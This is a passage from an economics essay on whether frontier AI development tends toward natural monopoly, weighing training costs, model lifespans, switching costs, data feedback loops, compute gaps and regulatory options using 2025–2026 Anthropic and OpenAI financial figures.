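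Yet the same economists thought the market of 2024 was close to pure price competition, and noted signs that some developers were charging less than it cost to run their models. Goldstein and Salib cite later prices as evidence of fierce competition. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text) for its o3 model, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025.

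Low prices don't settle the dispute, though, because they can also occur in a natural monopoly. In the worked example, two firms drive the price down to the cost of producing an answer, and then one of them leaves. An observer who looked only at prices before that firm left would think the market was healthy. To settle the dispute, one has to know whether developers are earning back what they spend on training, and in 2024 outsiders mostly didn't know.

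### Fixed cost against the size of the market

Goldstein and Salib accept that training is expensive and queries are cheap, but they reply that a fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large relative to demand. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, and by some guesses GPT-5 cost nearer $1 billion. Goldstein and Salib put the cost of answering ChatGPT's users at perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. If $1 billion in training costs and $5 billion in running costs bring in over $10 billion, they argue, the training cost isn't keeping rivals out.

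This is consistent with subadditive costs, since one firm with one training run would still be cheaper than two. But it shows that the duplication is affordable, which matters more in practice, because a market with enough revenue to cover several training runs can have several sellers as long as they don't compete on price alone.

Limited capacity is a better reason to doubt subadditivity itself. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If demand outgrows it, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. Trained weights don't limit capacity in this way, because a developer can copy them at almost no cost, but the data centres that run them do. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, which it said cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year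 contracts. A rival with spare chips could then have served some of Anthropic's new customers more cheaply than Anthropic did. But the premium probably reflects haste more than size, and may shrink as longer contracts begin.

In their reply, Goldstein and Salib also predict that fast followers will keep building models nearly as good as the leader's for much less money, because training methods improve quickly and the last bit of ability costs far more than the rest. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was clearly better than GPT-4, which had cost about twenty times as much, and only slightly worse than OpenAI's best model at the time. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway age in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months. The first company would have its line to itself for a few years, and then a competitor would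 build a second line for much less and undercut it.

### What the $5 million leaves out

The DeepSeek figure is the most disputed number in this debate. DeepSeek calculated it by pricing the chip-hours of V3's final training run at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Dylan Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis objected in January 2025 that this leaves out the cost of the research DeepSeek needed before it could train so cheaply. That research includes small trial runs and failed attempts, which a company repeating DeepSeek's achievement from scratch would also have to pay for.

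Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too, which could be added to its side of the comparison, and that now DeepSeek has done the work, anyone can train a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. The first point is fair, but OpenAI has given only a round figure for GPT-4. If that figure covers more than the final training run, the true difference is less than twentyfold. Some of the difference also comes from 21 months of progress. At the pace of improvement Goldstein and Salib cite, a model of GPT-4's level should have cost about $16 million by then.

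The claim that anyone can now repeat V3 is true, but it helps their case less than it seems to. Repeating V3 gets a company into the market once, with a model from 2024. To survive as a fast follower, a company has to match a newer model every few months, and each time somebody must first work out how. Only some of that knowledge comes free from other developers. So $5 million is a good estimate of what it cost to copy V3 after the fact, but a poor one of what it costs to run a business like DeepSeek's.

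### The ratio on 2026 figures

Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public, provides the figures needed to redo the calculation. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, which includes training, and less than a third to serving customers. Serving customers therefore took under $3 billion, and research and development took at least $4.5 billion. If all the spending that didn't serve customers went to research and development, that minimum rises to $5.9 billion.

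| | Fixed cost | Variable cost | Revenue | Fixed ÷ variable | Times that revenue, after variable cost, covers fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib's example | $1bn | $5bn | $10bn | 0.2 | 5 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, research at its lowest | $4.5bn | $3.0bn | $16.3bn | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, all other compute as research | $5.9bn | $3.0bn | $16.3bn | 2.0 | 2.2 |

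The ratio of fixed to variable cost is at least seven times as high as in the essay's example. Part of the increase comes from counting more costs. Goldstein and Salib used the price of a single training run, whereas Anthropic's research bill includes experiments, failures and work on models it hasn't released. The broader measure is better here because a developer can't get to the finished run without the other work. But the comparison is also between two companies, so it doesn't prove that the ratio rose this much at either.

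OpenAI's figures are less detailed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The revenue is almost exactly what Goldstein and Salib expected, but their example has only $6 billion of costs. Even if serving users cost three times their estimate, OpenAI would still have spent $19 billion on research, training, staff, sales and everything else. Not all of that is fixed, but a ratio of 0.2 still looks far too low for OpenAI as well.

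The trend in costs relative to revenue, the comparison Goldstein and Salib care about most, has been more favorable to their argument. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent about $1.70 on compute for every dollar of revenue. In the same months of 2026, it spent 57 cents, based on revenue of $33.24 billion and compute costs of $18.8 billion. The revenue figure comes from CNBC, as quoted in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*, and the compute figure comes from Sacra, an investment research company. Compute spending more than quadrupled between the two periods, while revenue grew thirteenfold.

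OpenAI's ratio of compute spending to revenue shows no such improvement. Its revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, from an annual rate of $13 billion to over $40 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*), but its compute spending has also been tripling each year (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic's own ratio got worse in its latest quarter, when compute spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, mainly because of the expensive short-term contracts.

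Whether Anthropic earns back its fixed costs depends on which costs one counts. Its revenue far exceeded its compute costs in the first half of the year, but about $8 billion in other operating costs left it with an operating loss of $693 million. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations or similar gifts under its donation programme. The company is therefore near break-even while its research budget grows several-fold in a year.

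The much larger losses in the headlines are a poor measure of training costs. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes Anthropic's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing. But the company's whole compute bill that quarter was $9.9 billion, and the operating loss already includes it. Most of the net loss over the first nine months came from revaluing convertible notes and other financial liabilities.

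These accounts also show that Korinek and Vipra's description of prices no longer fits Anthropic. Its customers paid more than five times what it spent on compute to serve them. Serving customers has other costs, but a textbook price war would have left almost nothing for research. A margin like this could be a sign of market power, but any developer needs one to pay for its research out of sales, so the margin alone is not enough to show that Anthropic has market power.

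A single company serving all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers, with one research programme the size of Anthropic's, would have saved roughly $9 billion to $12 billion a year in research compute at the first-half rate. That is around a tenth of what customers paid, as the two companies' combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year in August, by You and Bye's count. The saving would be smaller if the two research programmes find different things, as they often do, and larger if it included staff or if OpenAI's research costs more than Anthropic's. A monopolist that raised prices by more than a tenth would take back the whole saving. By this estimate, AI may well meet the definition of a natural monopoly, but the cost advantage of having one firm is modest, far smaller than that of having one set of railway tracks.

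### Paying the fixed cost again

An AI model earns most of its money within months, whereas a railway company can use its track for decades. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Many people simply switch to the newest version when it comes out, so not all of these customers would necessarily have left if Anthropic had kept selling its old models. But open-weight models are only months behind, so a developer that stopped releasing models would soon be charging for models no better than those available for free.

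This changes the arithmetic of how many firms a market can hold. Let a market leave m dollars a month after running costs, let a competitive model cost F, and let it last T months before it is out of date. If n firms share the market equally, they can all recover their costs only if

n × F ≤ m × T.

With m at $1 billion and F at $4 billion, a model that lasts a year can support three firms. If it lasts six months, the same market supports only one. Halving a model's life therefore reduces the number of competitors as much as doubling its cost, and Goldstein and Salib's example, which sets one training run against a year of revenue, is too optimistic if a developer needs two or three such runs a year. They attribute the industry's losses mostly to investment in research and growth rather than to past models losing money. That is probably right as accounting, but research that a developer must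 do to keep its customers belongs with the fixed costs.

Market growth may not solve this either, because developers choose how much to spend. The economist John Sutton argued in 1991 that in industries where firms win customers by spending on research or advertising, a bigger market leads the top firms to spend more, so F rises along with m and the market doesn't necessarily have room for more firms. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Over the past year its revenue grew faster than its compute spending, so spending doesn't always keep up with the market. Its contracts suggest that spending will now partly catch up, since about $448 billion of its commitments fall before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year.

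Those contracts also make inference partly a fixed cost, because a developer has to keep paying for compute even if people stop using the model. Anthropic warns investors that its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use, and that long-term customer contracts don't cover much of it. If demand fell short, it would owe money for idle chips, and producing an extra answer would cost it almost nothing. Developers in that position have a strong reason to cut prices below the full cost of the compute, which is how the price war in the worked example begins.

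However, a fixed cost that recurs every few months protects the leader less than a one-time cost it has already paid. A railway's competitors faced a rival whose track was already built, whereas Anthropic has yet to pay for its next model. Google was able to drop out of the leading group and return within a year partly because its competitors' old models had lost most of their value in the meantime. Short-lived models therefore leave room for fewer developers at a time, but they also make each developer's position less secure.

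The leader does carry money over from one round to the next. According to Sacra, Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes a share sale that would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough for about a year and a half of compute at the third-quarter rate. A developer whose last model sold badly has to get that money from another business, as Google and Meta can, or from investors, who will want to know why the next model should do better.

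## How a better model could win the market

A leader can use revenue from one model to fund the next only if customers keep paying, so the case for lasting dominance depends on how customers behave. People who expect dominance describe a feedback loop in which customers move to the best model and their use of it produces data that makes it better. Habits, stored context and integrations then make it hard to switch, and the revenue funds the next leading model. A company that also owns a cloud platform, a phone operating system or office software can steer people towards its own model.

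A better model can win rivals' customers only if those customers switch readily, but then the leader will lose them as soon as someone beats its model. The argument works best in a market full of new customers who choose the best model when they arrive and then stay, as has been the case in AI since 2023.

### Do customers go to the best model?

At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft received 30%. The whole market was worth only about $3 billion that year, and Korinek and Vipra list Anthropic among the "others". In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone took in $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. OpenAI had lost first place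 in revenue within three years, even though ChatGPT had more than 900 million users.

Anthropic's lead is smaller than those figures suggest. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer spends a dollar through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its cut of about 20 cents. If, say, $1 billion of OpenAI's quarterly revenue came from such cuts, its customers would have spent $5 billion through partners, and Anthropic's method would raise OpenAI's total by $4 billion, to $14 billion.

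OpenAI's early market share didn't protect it, but that is weak evidence that customers leave. Spending grew so fast that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI with new customers alone.

The second half of 2026 is a better test, because users' opinions of the two companies' models swung back and forth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that in the third quarter people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, while OpenAI's rose to nearly 50%. Yet Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue was about 63% in both quarters, so its unpopular models slowed its growth but barely reduced its share.

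OpenAI's revenue growth then stalled. Its annualised revenue (a recent rate of sales scaled up to a year) was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Park's Korean report of the same story, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026), adds that this was about 20% below an internal forecast and that neither consumers nor businesses had raised their spending as much as OpenAI expected. The Journal's sources blamed the weak launch of GPT-6.2, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, repeats that explanation. But the launch can't fully explain the stall, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out only in November, and it was close to Anthropic's best model on most tests and ahead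 on some.

Customers seem to consider quality when they decide how much more to spend. But neither company's revenue fell in its bad months, so there is no sign of the mass switching that a winner-takes-all market would require.

Many customers also have no single best model to move to. Goldstein and Salib point out that one model may be better at mathematics and another at programming, and that some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's. Such customers may keep paying two developers indefinitely, even if one developer's model is better on average. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found in 2025 that 37 of 100 large companies it surveyed used five or more models. Switching suppliers altogether was rarer. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in the same year that 11% of the teams it surveyed had switched in the past twelve months, while 66% had moved to a newer model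 from their existing supplier.

A company can keep its old supplier and still move most of its spending to another. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites payment data from the corporate-card company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026. A company that pays both developers counts as a customer of each, so the data don't show how many of Anthropic's new customers had left OpenAI.

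### Does use make a model better?

A product has network effects if each new user makes it more valuable to the others, as with a social network. A ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when a stranger joins. The nearest equivalent in AI is a data feedback loop, in which a developer trains its model on data from its users and the improved model attracts more users.

Korinek and Vipra list this loop among the forces that could make the market tip, or shrink from many sellers to one or a few. They have in mind the history of search engines and social networks, which also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a few companies came to dominate. Fierce competition in AI today is therefore weak evidence that the market won't tip later.

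Whether the loop runs away depends on its strength. Let R be the ratio of the leader's users to a rival's. Suppose that each doubling of R gives the leader b more points of quality, and that each point of quality doubles R k times over. After one trip round the loop,

log₂(new R) = k × b × log₂(R).

The leader's advantage grows if k × b is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In an invented example, a leader has four times as many users as its rival, and b is 1. If k is 1.5, the ratio rises to 8 after one round and almost 23 after two. If k is 0.5, it falls to 2 and then to 1.4, so a data advantage can exist without leading to monopoly. Switching costs make customers slower to move, which lowers k and slows the loop.

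The economist Joshua Gans showed in 2024 that the loop can even favour a company that is behind. If the value of extra data falls quickly enough, that company learns more from its next million users than the leader does.

Goldstein and Salib think b is now close to zero and sometimes negative. In April 2025 OpenAI had trouble with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that too much training on users' preferences makes a model worse. They also argue that progress now comes from reinforcement learning in environments that engineers build. An environment might contain a copy of a software project with a bug in it, along with tests that fail until the model fixes the bug. A developer can build thousands of these without any customers, but it needs engineers who can think of useful problems and reward the model for the right things.

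They concede that user data could matter again as developers train models for work that is hard to simulate. Their example is an electrician's job, which a model might learn by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. But they doubt that this would count as user data, since the developer might have to pay the person.

Lambert, writing for Interconnects in mid-2026, expects the data advantage to return much sooner, through coding agents. When someone uses Claude Code at work, the developer gets a real task and may also learn whether the person kept the result, corrected it or gave up. In online reinforcement learning, the developer keeps updating the model from such signals while people use it. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate open-weight ones, though he gives no measurements.

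In September 2025 the code editor Cursor described how it trained the small model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using more than 400 million requests a day and rewarding suggestions that people accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Data from live use can evidently improve a narrow model a good deal. But Cursor learns within seconds whether someone has accepted an edit, whereas the user of an agent that works for a day may not discover its mistakes for weeks. Cursor also wasn't a frontier developer, so the data may go to the company that owns the product rather than the one with the best model.

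On the usual tests, the gap for open-weight models is shortest in coding and agent work. If live use had given Anthropic and OpenAI a large advantage by 2026, followers should be furthest behind in coding, where the two companies have the most experience with agents. Lambert could reply that the advantage lies in reliability on varied real work, which those tests measure badly. Cloutier and colleagues' preference for Fable over a higher-scoring rival fits that reply, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Anthropic built better training environments.

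Businesses may also refuse to let a developer keep their data. Mowshowitz mentions "data retention issues" with Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weak quarter. User data probably matters more than Goldstein and Salib think, but nothing measured so far suggests that the feedback loop between user data and better models is strong enough to give one developer an ever-growing lead.

### What it costs to leave

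A person who has used one assistant for a year has learned how it works, and it may have stored their files, preferences and past conversations. A company has more to redo if it switches, because its engineers have written instructions that suit one model and connected that model to internal systems, and its lawyers and security staff have approved the supplier.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that these ties protect Anthropic better than its test scores do. Customers have built Claude Code into their compliance procedures and the systems that automatically test and release their software. The note says that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs don't decay. The second claim seems too strong, because switching costs fall when suppliers adopt common standards, and a good coding agent can do much of the work of moving a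 company to a rival.

Anthropic's contracts did little to keep its customers from leaving in the first half of 2026. About 80% of its revenue came from businesses that paid for what they used, and many could cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which was less than two months of sales at the third quarter's pace.

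Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were now spending nine times as much in total. This doesn't show that most of them stayed, because a few customers who spent far more could account for the increase. For example, if customers responsible for half of the original spending had left, the figure would still be 900% as long as the rest spent eighteen times as much.

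Large customers have the most to gain from switching suppliers. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, averaging about $2.2 million, while some 40 million smaller customers averaged about $230. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or more than $1.5 billion each on average. A company spending that much can afford engineers who work only on making sure it can switch, and it can threaten to leave to get a discount.

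Anthropic is now trying to lock in customers by offering lower rates to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. Korinek and Vipra warned that flat subscription fees discourage people from using several providers, and a minimum spend works in a similar way. Suppose a company has promised to spend $10 million and has used $6 million. The next $4 million of use costs it nothing extra, so a rival has to compete with a price of zero. If these contracts become common, switching will become much harder than it was in 2026, whichever model is best.

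### Owners of clouds, phones and office software

Vertical integration means one company works at several stages of production, for example by owning both the data centres and the models that run in them. It can lower prices, because the company doesn't pay a supplier's profit margin at each stage. It also lets the company harm rivals by refusing them something they need, which economists call foreclosure.

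Microsoft and Apple could each have pushed a model of their own, but both chose stronger models from other companies. Korinek and Vipra had worried most about Microsoft, which in 2024 was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing its own models. They wrote that Microsoft could use its position to "strangle OpenAI", but it hasn't done so. It gave up its exclusive right in January 2025, and that September it added Anthropic's models to its office software alongside OpenAI's. Apple, which controls the iPhone, announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini.

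Anthropic became the revenue leader without owning a phone operating system, an office suite or a large cloud. It depends on rivals for compute. Kahn counts at least $389.9 billion in purchases that Anthropic has promised to make from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, all of which also develop models.

A cloud owner with its own AI model might profit more from selling compute to a rival developer than from refusing. Suppose it earns 30 cents on each dollar of compute it sells to Anthropic, and Anthropic turns that dollar into $2 of sales. If the owner refuses to sell and Anthropic can't find the compute elsewhere, the owner loses 30 cents of profit and Anthropic loses $2 of sales. If the owner earns 40 cents on each dollar of its own model's sales, it must capture 75 cents of those lost sales, or about 38%, to break even. That is difficult while customers can turn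 to several other good models. With only two developers left, the owner might capture nearly all of the lost sales, so refusing to sell becomes more tempting as the number of competitors falls.

Some companies have already shut rivals out of platforms they own. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude other companies' general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, while its own assistant stayed in the app. Korinek and Vipra also describe how companies with large stores of data train on that data while blocking others from collecting it. Google can do this with YouTube, and Musk's xAI can do it with X.

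Goldstein and Salib leave vertical integration out of their main argument but note that it can also increase competition. Google became a challenger to Nvidia by designing chips for its own use. Owning distribution can plausibly keep a slightly weaker model in business, but there is less evidence that it can make a much weaker model win.

### Who has the stronger reason to build the next model?

Even a leader with plenty of money may not want to spend it on replacing its own product. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a secure monopolist has less reason to innovate than an outsider, because part of the new product's profit replaces profit from the old one. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery answered in 1982 that a monopolist facing entry has more reason to innovate than the entrant, because it could lose its monopoly. An invented example shows how both can be right.

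| Who builds the new model | Leader's yearly profit | Newcomer's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $10bn | $0 |
| The leader | $12bn | $0 |
| The newcomer | $4bn | $6bn |

If the leader feels safe, it would pay at most $2 billion a year for the new model, because its earnings would rise only from $10 billion to $12 billion. The newcomer would pay up to $6 billion. This difference is Arrow's replacement effect. But if the newcomer will build the model unless the leader does so first, the leader would earn $12 billion by building it and only $4 billion otherwise. It would then pay up to $8 billion and outbid the newcomer. This is Gilbert and Newbery's result, which holds whenever a monopolist earns more than two competitors earn together.

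Arrow's effect may help explain why Google was slow with chatbots. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by 2017, and the company had money and computing power that no start-up could match. But it also had a search business that a good chatbot might replace, while OpenAI had no such business to protect. Korinek and Vipra say that the rise of language models also took Google by surprise, however, so protecting search profits may not have been the main reason.

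The threat of entry is the better explanation for the frontier developers of 2026. A model soon loses its revenue whether or not its developer replaces it, so developers have little existing profit to protect. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. That reading suggests Anthropic does not see itself as a secure monopolist.

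However, Gilbert and Newbery's conclusion that the monopoly persists doesn't carry over to AI, because the winner in their model gets a patent that shuts the other company out. The developer of the best AI model usually loses its advantage within months, when a rival matches it. Fear of entry therefore explains why leaders keep spending heavily, but the spending gives them a temporary lead rather than a monopoly. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that Arrow's effect can also apply when nobody knows who will make the discovery first, because the incumbent keeps earning its old profits while it waits.

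The next lead also depends only loosely on revenue, because investors pay for much of the research. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But OpenAI, which was second in revenue and had much larger losses, still had more than $130 billion in cash on the same date, according to Park.

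Investors do consider revenue, though. Park reports that OpenAI, last valued at $1.25 trillion, recently reduced both the size of a funding round and the valuation it was seeking. A developer can fall behind for a few quarters and still afford the next model, but investors would probably be much less willing to fund it after several bad years.

### Prices for old abilities and new ones

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen fast. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The price of the best model has not followed this trend. OpenAI doubled its main model's list price per million input tokens in seven months, from $1.25 for GPT-5 to $1.75 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and $2.50 for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

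Anthropic's accounts also show less pressure on prices than there was in the early market. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 3% of what its third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. The price of GPT-4's output at first fell by an average of about a third every three months. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's figure covers everything its customers bought.

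Higher prices for the top models could come from market power or from higher costs, since a larger model needs more compute for each answer. Profit margins would help to tell these apart. Anthropic's operating margin, excluding share-based pay and charges for its donation programme, fell from 19% to 15% between the second and third quarters. A company that could raise its prices at will should have been able to pass on its higher compute costs.

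Goldstein and Salib's account of the market fits both price trends. In their account, a developer can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its best model can do and no open-weight model can. Followers keep removing tasks from that set by catching up, and the leader keeps adding new ones. The leader therefore has market power over only those tasks, and only for as long as its lead on each one lasts.

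### Regulate now or wait?

Narechania and Sitaraman would act before a monopoly forms, using rules borrowed from railway and electricity regulation to let an authority control prices and require companies to treat customers equally. Governments could also separate the layers of the industry, for instance by stopping cloud companies from owning model developers. A public option would add a state-run AI service, and cooperative governance would give users a share of the profits.

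Some of these proposals conflict. Utility regulation would leave one company dominant and try to control it, while a public option would try to give that company a competitor. Goldstein and Salib object most strongly to utility regulation, because a regulator that sets prices and quality has to know roughly what the product should be, and even leading researchers disagree about how to improve AI. Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make expensive bets, most of which will fail.

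They also doubt that a public developer could compete for engineers when Meta had reportedly offered some of them pay packages of $100 million. They make an exception for a state project with a goal that private companies won't pursue. They say there are no profits to share with users because the developers are spending everything they earn on research.

Their case for waiting relies on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, a company invests in research to win a temporary monopoly, which ends when someone else makes the next discovery. Simplified, the value of a discovery is

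V = π / (r + λ),

where π is the yearly profit, r the interest rate and λ the average number of times a year that a new discovery replaces the old one. With a profit of $10 billion and an interest rate of 10%, a discovery that nobody ever replaces is worth $100 billion. If a rival replaces it after six months on average, λ is 2 and the value falls to about $4.8 billion. A regulator that reduces π makes research less attractive still.

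Goldstein and Salib conclude that innovation is fastest in a "sweet spot", where competition pushes companies to innovate but still leaves them enough profit to make it worthwhile. They think AI may be close to it, with about four developers at the front and followers a few months behind. The idea of a sweet spot comes from a 2005 paper by Aghion, Howitt and three other economists, which used data on British companies. Nobody has measured where the sweet spot lies for AI, and the same idea could also support the worry that followers already copy too quickly for research to be profitable.

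Waiting is risky too. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge the argument that a true monopolist could resist regulation better than today's companies can. Korinek and Vipra add that action in digital markets has often come too late, because a company that buys a rival can absorb its technology before an authority undoes the merger. They recommend milder measures, such as common technical standards that make it easier to change supplier, closer scrutiny of acquisitions and rules against favouring one's own products. They also suggest sharing data and research results, but warn that this could conflict with privacy and safety.

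The case for waiting to regulate is strong for price controls, because they would directly reduce the reward for research. It is much weaker for rules on exclusive contracts or on access to phones and messaging apps. These rules take away little of what a developer earns by having a better model, and they keep the market open to the next better model.

### What the authorities have done

American, British and European competition authorities issued a joint statement on AI in July 2024. They named three main risks: control of scarce inputs, the extension of existing market power, and partnerships between large companies.

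Investigations of the partnerships have mostly ended without penalties. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. A year later its staff reported that such deals could raise switching costs and give cloud companies sensitive information about their partners, but ordered no changes. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 and 2025 that none of the three deals qualified for investigation under its merger rules. It treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the start-up Inflection's staff as a merger, but cleared it. Microsoft had also paid Inflection $650 million for a licence, and Korinek and Vipra call the whole arrangement an acquisition by proxy.

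Authorities have gone further on distribution. An American judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he barred it from exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and extended the ban to its Gemini app. Google can still pay phone makers to carry Gemini, but not on condition that they exclude rivals. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become serious competitors to search engines.

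In October 2025, Britain's competition authority gave itself the power to set special rules for Google's search business. Those rules can cover the AI answers in search results but not the Gemini assistant. In December, the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's ban on rival chatbots on WhatsApp, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban while it pursued its own case.

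## Compute: the leader's advantage and the falling cost of catching up

A rival needs a good model to benefit from fair access to phones, office software and customers, and building one takes compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, spent together. OpenAI's advantage over them was even larger. Yet in July 2026 CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only about six months behind the frontier. A tenfold advantage in compute may be the main reason followers stay behind at all, but it evidently doesn't produce a lead of many years.

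### What extra compute buys

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers. MiniMax and Zhipu together must therefore have spent less than $680 million.

A developer with more compute for the final training run can train a larger model on more text. But most of a developer's compute goes to experiments. Researchers try a new method on a small model first because that takes less compute, but many methods that help a small model do little for a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described this problem. Researchers therefore have to test a promising idea in a series of larger and larger trials, and a developer with ten times the compute can run many more of them.

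The rest of the compute serves users. A developer that runs short of chips has to turn customers away, slow the service or give shorter answers.

Among the leaders, the company with the most compute hasn't always had the best model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* concludes that Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That implies OpenAI spent about $17 billion in 2025, roughly two and a half times as much as Anthropic. A year later, the two companies' best models were roughly level. Good research can apparently make up for that much less compute, at least for a while.

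### Can efficiency close a tenfold gap?

To catch up, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has to use it more efficiently. A new technique that helps both equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged, so the follower needs gains that the leader doesn't share. Epoch AI doubts that the follower can find enough of them.

The follower could invent better methods than the leader. DeepSeek, for example, has published original methods for saving compute. The follower also has some reason to take risks, because a small training run that fails wastes far less compute than a large one. But a developer with more compute can test more ideas. OpenAI and Google, two of the developers with the most compute, developed modern language models, the laws describing how ability grows with scale, and reasoning models.

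Copying the leader's ideas saves a follower some research, but copying takes time and the leader can copy back. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for a training run, while the leader moved further ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if copying gave them everything they needed. Epoch AI thinks training on a rival's outputs helps a follower most, and guesses that it makes the gap several times smaller without closing it.

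Epoch AI admits that its evidence is limited, and its conclusion is about matching the leading models, not staying a few months behind them. That conclusion has held up so far, since Kimi K3, released three months after the essay, still trailed the best public model. But the tenfold figure comes from two fairly small companies. Alibaba and Tencent run large cloud businesses, and outsiders know little about how much of their cloud compute their model teams can use.

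### Diminishing returns to compute

A follower loses less from having little compute than the tenfold figure suggests. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their error in predicting text. They found that this error follows a power law:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the error falls by 11%. A hundred times the compute lowers it by 21%. To halve the error, a developer needs 2^20 (about a million) times the compute. A follower with the leader's methods and a tenth of its compute would have an error only 12% higher.

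A small difference in error can still matter a lot on long tasks. An agent that has to get 100 steps right in a row completes 37% of its tasks if it gets each step right 99% of the time, but only 13% if it gets each step right 98% of the time. So the leader may have a much more useful product even if its extra compute has made its model only slightly better at prediction. The exponent of 0.05 also describes only pretraining, and leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning and from letting a model work for longer.

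### How fast the cost of a fixed ability falls

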